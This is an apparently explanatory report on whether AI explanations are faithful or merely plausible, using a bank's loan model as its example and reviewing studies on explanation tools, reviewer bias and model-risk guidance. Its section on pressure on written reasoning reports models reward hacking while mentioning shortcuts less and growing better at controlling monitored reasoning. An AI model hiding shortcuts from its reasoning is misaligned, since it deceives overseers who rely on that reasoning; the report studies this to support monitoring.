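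If two tools each list their top five features for a loan refusal and three features appear on both lists, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, or to push the prediction in the same direction. Another measure compares how the tools order chosen pairs of features, such as salary and credit score, a pair that one data scientist in the interviews often checked in loan approvals.

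For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features, perhaps because more features can be ranked in more ways. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

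Krishna and colleagues found no accepted way to settle these disagreements. In 86 per cent of responses to their user study, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, 66.7 per cent of the time.

A validator who sees every tool's results can tell whether a match depended on the choice of tool. But agreement between tools is less reassuring when they work in similar ways. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which is unsurprising because SmoothGrad commonly averages gradients over noisy copies of the same input.

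Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation tools disagree about a model when they train it. This could spare users some confusion, but a validator could no longer treat agreement between those tools as an independent check, and would need to know what the developers had trained the model to do.

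### Training a model to have the expected reasons

Developers have good reasons to influence how a model reaches its answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. These patients were actually at greater risk, but had done better because hospitals gave them better care. A hospital that used the model to set priorities could have put them in danger.

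Ross and colleagues proposed a method of training that penalises unexpected reasons as well as wrong answers. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter. The model then learns by making the following total as small as possible:

total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × (sensitivity to the marked inputs)² + a small penalty for large weights

Sensitivity here means the gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. λ sets how strongly training discourages reliance on the marked inputs.

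The researchers first tried this on small images that a model could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without guidance, the model always learned the rule about the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the rule about the top row. They needed to mark about 5 per cent of the images, or as few as 50 if every training batch included marked ones.

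The method can improve a model. In another experiment, the researchers added a grey patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The ordinary model scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in the test, because it had learned to identify digits by the patch's shade. Penalising sensitivity to the patch solved the problem.

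In both experiments the penalty changed what the model did, so the new explanation could be faithful as well as plausible. Ross and colleagues state that this depends on the explanations describing the model's behaviour faithfully. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to one input at a time. If the lender's developers penalise sensitivity to an applicant's postcode, the model may still infer the neighbourhood from the branch where the person applied, and the explanation will give the postcode almost no weight. A credit officer would approve of that explanation even though the model continued to reject applicants because of where they live.

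Removing or changing the suspect information is a better test than reading the explanation. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that a model could use either to predict the label. The model's average accuracy was 92 per cent, but it fell to 81 per cent without the flower measurements, so the model had clearly been using them. Yet LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model to the predictions around one case, named only one important input, a tumour measurement. A doctor might well have accepted that explanation. The validator could likewise change the postcode, branch and other clues to location together and see whether the refusals change.

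### Pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One example is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing the job. If training penalises the model for discussing shortcuts, it may mention them less but take them just as often.

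Google measured this effect by analysing an existing run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

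Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was becoming more honest. The 61 per cent figure counts words and the 36.4 per cent figure counts shortcuts, so they measure different things, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. The direction is still clear. In a comparable run without this direct pressure on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure caused the decline.

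Avoiding such pressure may not be enough. OpenAI researchers have studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control could more easily leave things out. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and with training on text from other models. They call their measures imperfect but expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Cheng also notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually high control, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

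Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it looked for them in the solutions as well as the reasoning. Auditors need similar evidence of what the model did, such as the program it wrote or its answers when someone plants a misleading cue. They also need to know whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning.

### Explanations from the writer's own knowledge

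Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on a model's written reasoning by using a second language model to describe its activations in words. This second model, the verbaliser, receives the target model's activations and answers questions about them. The answers are easy to read, but they can include the verbaliser's own knowledge of the world.

Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications, and after a refusal a verbaliser describes the model's activations as "concern about debt relative to income". The activations carry information about the applicant's debts because the model has just read the application. The verbaliser may have got the debts from the activations and added the concern from what it learned about lending in training. It could have written the same sentence if the model had refused the applicant because of their surname. The verbaliser was trained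 on many of the same kinds of text that credit officers read, so its guesses will tend to sound right to them.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether verbalisers report information available only from inside the target model. On a common task, extracting features of the input, a method could score well without access to the target model's activations. Success on this task may therefore show only that the activations contain information from the input, which the reviewer already has.

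The study also included controlled tests in which the target and the verbaliser had different knowledge. The verbalisers could fail to report the target's knowledge, and their descriptions often reflected their own knowledge of the world instead. The study still presents verbalisation as a promising way to describe activations, but recommends much more care in choosing the tasks used to evaluate it.

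A reviewer can first give a language model the same input and question as the verbaliser, but without the activations. Suppose it answers 78 per cent of the questions correctly and the verbaliser answers 80 per cent. The activations have then added very little. A harder test is to train the target to refuse applicants for a reason nobody would guess, such as an even number of letters in their surname, without revealing that rule to the verbaliser. If the verbaliser still wrote about debt, its earlier agreement with the credit officers would be weak evidence that its explanations were true.

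## How reviewers' beliefs affect their judgement of explanations

An unfaithful explanation misleads reviewers only if they accept it, and people tend to accept explanations that fit what they already believe. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. He covers Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which holds that people accept an explanation more readily if it is consistent with their prior beliefs. They also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes and account for more events.

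In one experiment, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This could be sensible, since three causes seldom coincide. But when Lombrozo told people how common each disease was in a similar task, they chose a combination of diseases only when it was much more likely than a single disease.

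Miller concludes that coherence, simplicity and generality matter at least as much as likelihood when people judge an explanation. "Debt relative to income" is coherent because it fits what credit officers already believe, simple because it is a single cause, and general because it covers most of the lender's refusals.

### Belief bias in tests of explanations

Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is rather than by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, showed that this bias can change which explanation tool looks best. They asked 123 online workers to predict a language model's answers, right or wrong, to questions about short passages. One model usually answered correctly. Another simply picked the first place in the passage where the last word of the question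 appeared.

Some participants also saw the ten words that mattered most to the model, according to either the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Everyone saw the model's real answer after each question. Without explanations, participants predicted the foolish model's answer only 16 per cent of the time, and gave the correct answer 48 per cent of the time. Explanations helped a great deal:

| Share of the model's answers that participants predicted | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
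|---|---|---|
| **Good model** | 79% | 84% |
| **Foolish model** | 69% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would have preferred Integrated Gradients. But the plain gradient did better with the foolish model, where participants' knowledge of the right answer could not help them.

In a second experiment, 48 workers compared explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other was the foolish one, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89 per cent with the plain gradient. When the good model was paired with a mediocre one, they chose correctly 85 per cent of the time with the plain gradient but 52 per cent with Integrated Gradients, about the same as guessing. González and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients might still be the more faithful tool, and that engineers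 might find it more useful than online workers did.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird, a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. Of the four explanation methods, GradCAM and BagNet highlight regions of the photograph, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of it to parts of earlier photographs.

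| | Correct predictions that participants believed | Wrong predictions that participants believed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GradCAM** | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| **BagNet** | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| **ProtoPNet** | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| **ProtoTree** | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |

The last column divides the first by the second. The ratios are close to 1, so the model was only slightly more likely to be right when a participant was convinced than when one was not. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot separate the explanations' effect on belief from a general willingness to trust the model.

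*From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

However, good-sounding explanations do not always make people follow an AI system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI system that was right only half the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which the researchers had made by picking a random line of the lyrics and having ChatGPT write a justification around it.

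Of the 40 people who saw these explanations, seven changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with 10 of the 40 in the other group. Yet the group with explanations reported more trust in the AI, with a median score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. The difference in switching was not statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had done better before seeing any predictions, which may have made its members less willing to switch.

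The researchers had told participants that the AI was given only the artist, country and lyrics, but some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery. Nobody pointed this out in their comments, and only two of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility called them implausible.

Giving people time to check an answer may not help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions about surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. Their online research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This was true even of participants who earned a bonus for each correct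 answer.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. Misleading material online may also have contributed, since the questions were hard. Ten other people answered without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73 per cent of the time, about as often as the 106 participants in the main study. Two of the ten did better than everyone in the main study.

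### The case against plausibility as a goal

None of these experiments involved bank validators, but there is some evidence from other professionals. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. The surgeons gave their own grade, saw a model's grade with a map of the regions behind it, and then made a final decision. They also scored how well each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average score was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. This does not prove that the maps changed anyone's mind, because surgeons who agreed with the model from the start may have liked its maps more.

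Jin and colleagues argue that developers should not choose or adjust explanation tools to make explanations more plausible, because a tool that makes every explanation more convincing also makes the model's mistakes more convincing. When they compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans, the methods with the most plausible explanations also tended to produce the most plausible explanations of wrong answers. The methods also differed in faithfulness, which may account for part of this pattern.

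They also prove that if plausibility has nothing to do with whether the model is right, a person and a model cannot together do better than the better of the two alone. In their simplified set-up, the person either accepts the model's answer or relies on her own judgement:

team accuracy = share of cases where the model is right and she accepts its answer + share of cases where she rejects its answer × her own accuracy

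Suppose a credit officer is right about 70 per cent of applicants, a model is right about 80 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she accepts three quarters of the model's answers regardless of whether they are right, and uses her own judgement for the rest, 77.5 per cent of the final decisions are right, fewer than if she accepted every answer. If she accepts 90 per cent of the model's right answers but only 40 per cent of its wrong ones, 86 per cent of decisions are right. At the acceptance rates Kim and colleagues measured for GradCAM, 78 per cent would be right, still fewer than with the model alone.

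Jin and colleagues therefore propose that explanations should be more plausible when the model's decision is correct than when it is wrong. Developers could measure this correlation and try to increase it. In the group's earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4 for 16 existing explanation methods.

A tool that met this goal would help a credit officer decide which refusals to overturn, but its explanations might still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, would meet the goal very well. Jin and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate minimum requirement. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports this separation with experiments on image models. Two ways of training a model to use the intended evidence improved the plausibility of its explanations more consistently than their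 faithfulness. A third reduced the model's dependence on shortcuts but could make its explanations less faithful.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit from explanations that put plausibility in their own context ahead of an exact account of the model, because technically correct explanations can be unintelligible to them. It acknowledges that the more plausible explanations may be inaccurate. Miller likewise suggests that designers who want to build trust could give simplicity and coherence at least as much weight as likelihood. This may be good advice for writing to a loan applicant, but a validator needs evidence about the model, and making an explanation more readable does not improve that evidence.

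### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies of its effects. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. Green and Chen found that deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and colleagues tested deciding first along with two other ways of making people think for themselves. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less.

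Recording a judgement only partly protects reviewers against being misled. Recchia and colleagues' participants had recorded their initial beliefs and still became more confident in wrong answers. People can also become attached to what they wrote down. In the song-contest experiment, participants whose first answer was wrong switched only about 11 per cent of the time when the AI gave the right one.

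People may also not read an explanation carefully when the AI agrees with them. In a 2025 study, Spillner and colleagues had 283 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. In one easy case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the other option. Of those who saw that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction. A validator who finds debt relative to income at the top of the list, as she expected, may also stop reading there.

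These experiments recorded people's answers, whereas the validator would record the reasons she expects the model to have. None of them measured whether recording expected reasons helps reviewers notice unfaithful explanations. It would at least prevent her from changing her expectation to fit the result, so it belongs in a fuller standard for interpretability claims.

Reviewers could also judge a real explanation mixed in with false ones, without knowing which is real. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this. They showed participants four explanations of the same photograph, each supporting a different bird species, hid the species names, and asked which prediction was correct. With GradCAM, participants chose correctly 71 per cent of the time when the model had identified the bird correctly. When the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed, they chose correctly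 only 26 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give (25 per cent).

The task both hid the names and mixed in false answers, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two measures. The false explanations were also real explanations of wrong predictions, not fabricated accounts of the model. To test whether credit officers accept unfaithful explanations, the validator could mix in explanations from a model that the developers trained on shuffled repayment records. The share that the officers accepted would help her estimate how often an unfaithful explanation matches their expectations, which she needs for the likelihood ratio.

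Showing reviewers the case for a rival answer has had mixed results. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a language model about hard problems, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. Across all the questions, they were 73 per cent accurate and the others 69 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

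### When expert intuition helps

Experts' beliefs are often right, and even untrained people can have good intuitions given the right information. In a small trial before the song-contest study, people who knew only the artist, country and lyrics told winners from losers 66 per cent of the time, while those who watched the performances did so 84 per cent of the time.

Intuition helps most when the reviewer knows something the model has not learned. Chen and colleagues, cited by Spillner and colleagues, argue that explanations are useful only to people who can tell from their own knowledge whether the model's reasoning is sound. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations did not improve decisions when people and the model made mistakes on the same cases. A credit officer who has seen only the kinds of loans in the training data may make the same mistakes as the model, but one who has worked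 through a recession may notice when the model is wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, as reported by Recchia and colleagues, similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. This advantage may shrink as models improve. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both unaided people and the model. On factual questions, much of the gain may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This helps on fewer questions when the model can answer more of them correctly.

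A credit officer can use knowledge of borrowers to judge whether a refusal is right, but needs knowledge of the model to judge whether an explanation is faithful. In González and colleagues' study, participants who saw only the foolish model's real answers did not learn its rule, but those who also saw explanations became much better at predicting its answers. The validator could give credit officers similar practice by having them predict the loan model's decisions from its explanations and then showing them the actual decisions.

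## What expert expectations catch and what they miss

Credit officers who cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful may still notice that it describes a bad model. Doctors have caught bad medical models this way, sometimes before any patient was harmed. But some models have found patterns that experts did not expect and that turned out to be real, and a reviewer who accepted only familiar reasons would have rejected those patterns.

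### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma example that Ross and colleagues used comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

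A less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the project, the researchers asked doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma received better care, usually immediate admission to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn that care.

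The explanation was faithful because the rules were the model itself, and the model described the records correctly. The rule was dangerous only as a guide to treatment. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because those patients had received the same care, so the rule would have predicted their survival well. Caruana and colleagues add that researchers usually cannot ethically vary patients' care to collect better data. The doctors knew something about the patients that was missing from the model's inputs.

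The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they could not tell whether the networks had learned other similar patterns, such as one for pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could remove it by changing one number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more accurate model that people can still read term by term:

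risk score = baseline + one term for each input + terms for a few pairs of inputs

The new model again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the lung disease and chest pain patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and want someone to investigate before changing the model. According to the account of the project, nobody needs medical training to find the asthma rule odd. The other two patterns may be just as dangerous, but nobody noticed them in the original study.

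Whether such a pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the uncorrected model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get.

### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

Expert knowledge played a smaller part in exposing a fault in models that read chest X-rays. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital were positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health and Indiana University's network.

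A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The high combined score probably came from the network distinguishing the two hospitals, because ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861.

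Zech and colleagues tested this idea by changing how common pneumonia was in the training data from each hospital:

| Share of X-rays with pneumonia in the training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same hospitals | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network did at home and the worse it did elsewhere.

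They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. A radiologist would know at once that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia. But these heat maps explained the hospital network. The pneumonia network's fault had shown up on the X-rays from Indiana, and nobody had found it by looking at an explanation of that network.

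A heat map of the pneumonia network might have reassured a radiologist. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty. A network could therefore identify the hospital from the lung area of the image, and the map would highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would expect.

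### Why the check is still attractive

Zech and colleagues needed thousands of X-rays with diagnoses from a third hospital system to find their problem, while the pneumonia researchers found theirs by asking one question at a meeting. A validator can read a list of a loan model's main reasons in an afternoon, but she may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default. For a new type of loan, there may be no past defaults to test against. If the list shows that missed payments lower the predicted risk, she can delay the launch and look for an error in the data before the lender makes any loans.

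Familiar reasons also help the people a model affects. An applicant who learns that a lender refused her a loan because of a missed payment can show that she paid, or argue that one late payment during an illness should not count. She could do very little with a reason that combined 40 inputs in a way no credit officer recognised.

But her objection can succeed only if the explanation is faithful. If the model actually refused her because of her postcode, correcting the payment record will not change the decision, and she will have used her one appeal on the wrong point.

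### Findings that experts had not expected

Pathologists grade breast cancers under the microscope by three features of the epithelial cells, the type of cell in which these cancers begin. The method goes back to 1928. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) built a program that measured 6,642 features of each image, including features of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells.

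They trained a model on 248 Dutch patients to predict who would be alive five years after surgery, and tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver. Eleven features contributed reliably to the predictions, eight describing the epithelium and three the stroma. A model using only the three stromal features predicted survival in Vancouver better than one using the eight epithelial features. This test depended on how long the Vancouver patients lived, not on the pathologists' opinion of the stroma.

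The result had weaknesses. Each image showed only a tiny piece of the tumour, and when a patient had two images, the model put both in the same risk group only 69 per cent of the time. The program also relied on examples labelled by a pathologist to learn to tell stroma from epithelium. When Beck and colleagues left out the Vancouver examples, the model's survival predictions for Vancouver patients were no longer statistically significant.

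Later work on larger groups of patients supports the main finding. *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis* (Amgad, Hodge and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model predicted survival better than pathologists' grades, largely because of stromal and immune features. A version limited to epithelial features and the standard laboratory tests separated high-risk from low-risk patients less well than the full model in two groups, and about equally well in a third group with more advanced cancers.

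Nobody blocked either model for giving unfamiliar explanations. Judging by the limited version, if a reviewer had insisted on the features that pathologists already used, or if developers had penalised the model for relying on the stroma, the predictions would probably have been worse, even though the explanations would have looked better.

Expert opinion can also limit a model that learns to reproduce experts' answers. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Patients from disadvantaged groups tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that some people wondered whether stress or something else outside the knee was making the pain worse.

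In 2021, a team that included the computer scientist Jure Leskovec published a neural network trained to predict the knee pain that patients reported, instead of the radiologists' grade. The team trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes. Allowing for severity as graded by radiologists accounted for 9 per cent of the racial difference in pain, while using the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a cause in the knee that the usual grades don't capture. A network trained to copy those grades would have agreed with the radiologists and failed to detect that cause.

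Like the networks that Zech and colleagues studied, this one picked up something in X-rays that doctors do not normally grade. A radiologist would have been equally surprised in both cases, even though the networks in Zech's study had detected a sign of the hospital and this one had probably detected a sign of disease.

Experts can sometimes learn from a model that surprises them. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its neural network for concepts behind its choice of moves. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new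 positions, though the sample was small and practice may explain some of the improvement. If the researchers had kept only concepts that grandmasters already recognised, they would have had nothing new to teach them.

### Errors that the model and the reviewer share

When an explanation surprises a reviewer, she at least has a reason to look further. If she and the model make the same mistake, the explanation matches what she expected and gives her no reason to check it.

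In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008) examined what investment bank analysts had written about mortgages before the American housing crash. The analysts understood that falling house prices would cause heavy losses, but they thought a large fall unlikely. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that a group of subprime loans would lose about 17 per cent if prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years. They called this scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5 per cent chance.

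A faithful explanation of a mortgage model would have shown these analysts that defaults depended heavily on house prices, and they would have correctly agreed. They were wrong about how likely prices were to fall, which a list of the model's inputs would not have told them. If the model had also included a price forecast based on recent years, the analysts would probably have found it reasonable, because they had lived through the same years.

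A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether mistakes are shared. Suppose a credit officer and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question about borrowers, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are both wrong is:

P(wrong, given agreement) = P(both wrong) ÷ [P(both wrong) + P(both right)]

| Mistakes in common | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
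|---|---|---|---|
| Only by coincidence | 1% | 81% | 1.2% |
| Half of them | 5% | 85% | 5.6% |
| All of them | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Agreement between an expert and a model is excellent evidence that the answer is right if their mistakes are unrelated. But if each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and they make all the same mistakes, they always agree, and the chance of error stays at 10 per cent. The validator can't tell from the agreement alone whether their mistakes are shared. Asking more credit officers will not help her much if they all learned the business in the same boom, but checking records from a period when prices fell might.

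### Surprising explanations as hypotheses

Some researchers defend post hoc explanations, which a separate tool produces after training, even though such tools only approximate the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists have always learned from simplified models, and that an imperfect explanation can be valuable if its users know its limits and test what it suggests.

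Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but explanations of the best model also highlighted two other cell types and nerve tissue. Klein and colleagues then turned these observations into measurable quantities, such as the distance between fat cells and clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

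Critics object that people read what they want into such explanations. Oh replies that human experts also have confirmation bias, and that science handles this by testing experts' ideas instead of ignoring experts. This is a good reply when someone runs the test, but it is less helpful when a validator approves an explanation because it seems sensible, without testing it.

The test also has to fit the claim. Klein and colleagues' finding about fat cells rests on tissue measurements. It could be true even if the explanation had misdescribed the model, so it does not show that the explanation was faithful. That may not matter to scientists who want to understand diabetes, but a validator wants to know about the model and so has to test the explanation on it. Oh acknowledges that the argument relies mainly on one case study and does not set out how to measure whether an explanation is accurate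 enough.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Why do explanations fail?* after reviewing how explanations go wrong. They call an explanation counterintuitive if it is faithful but contradicts what an expert knows. They argue that such an explanation is not necessarily a failure, because it may help people fix the model or discover something. However, it may also lead experts to stop trusting accurate predictions.

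One remedy Bove and colleagues list is to change the model so that its explanations fit users' knowledge. Doing this to the pneumonia model without further inquiry could have removed the asthma rule but left the patterns for lung disease and chest pain in place, without anyone learning that all three had the same cause. But Bove and colleagues also find it odd when developers retrain a model to suit an explanation tool. They recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without involving users. Until someone has checked, a strange explanation is as ambiguous as any other mismatch.

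### Screening models and directing inquiry

Expert reactions are most useful for deciding where to look. If an explanation shows that longer employment raises the predicted risk of default, the validator can ask which borrowers produce that pattern. Perhaps the lender gave long-serving employees larger loans, or a large local employer closed. Each possibility can be checked against different records, and she should do this before asking the developers to remove the effect. The pneumonia researchers were justified in correcting the asthma rule because the doctors could explain where it came from.

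The same reactions are much less useful for approving models. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious fault, and experts object to the explanations of eight of the faulty models and eight of the sound ones. Half of the 16 models they object to are faulty, so those 16 are worth investigating. But 12 of the 84 models that pass are also faulty. Passing lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20 to about 14 per cent. The faulty models that pass are the ones whose explanations look reasonable to experts, so a second panel with the same beliefs would pass most of them again.

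## How banks review whether a model makes sense

Asking experts whether a model's reasoning looks right is only one part of how a bank validates it. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set out the other parts in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. This section describes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a nearly identical text for the banks that agency supervises. All three agencies issued a revision, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026.

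Both versions divide validation into three elements. A review of conceptual soundness examines the quality of a model's design, assumptions and data choices, and the evidence behind them. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as intended when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Back-testing is one form of this comparison, and it uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

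To assess the loan model's conceptual soundness, reviewers consider, among other things, whether higher debt relative to income should raise the predicted risk. In outcomes analysis, they check whether about 6 per cent of borrowers with a predicted risk of 6 per cent actually default.

### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which contains the revised text, keeps the three elements but asks less of banks.

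| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Force** | Sets out "supervisory expectations" | Not enforceable, and ignoring it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism |
| **Size of bank** | The FDIC generally exempts banks with less than $1 billion in assets | Mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| **AI** | Not mentioned | Covers AI models in general, but not generative or agentic AI |
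| **Review of a model's theory** | Expected | May give way to other assessments where these are more practical |
| **Regular review** | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |

Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. The guidance may also matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

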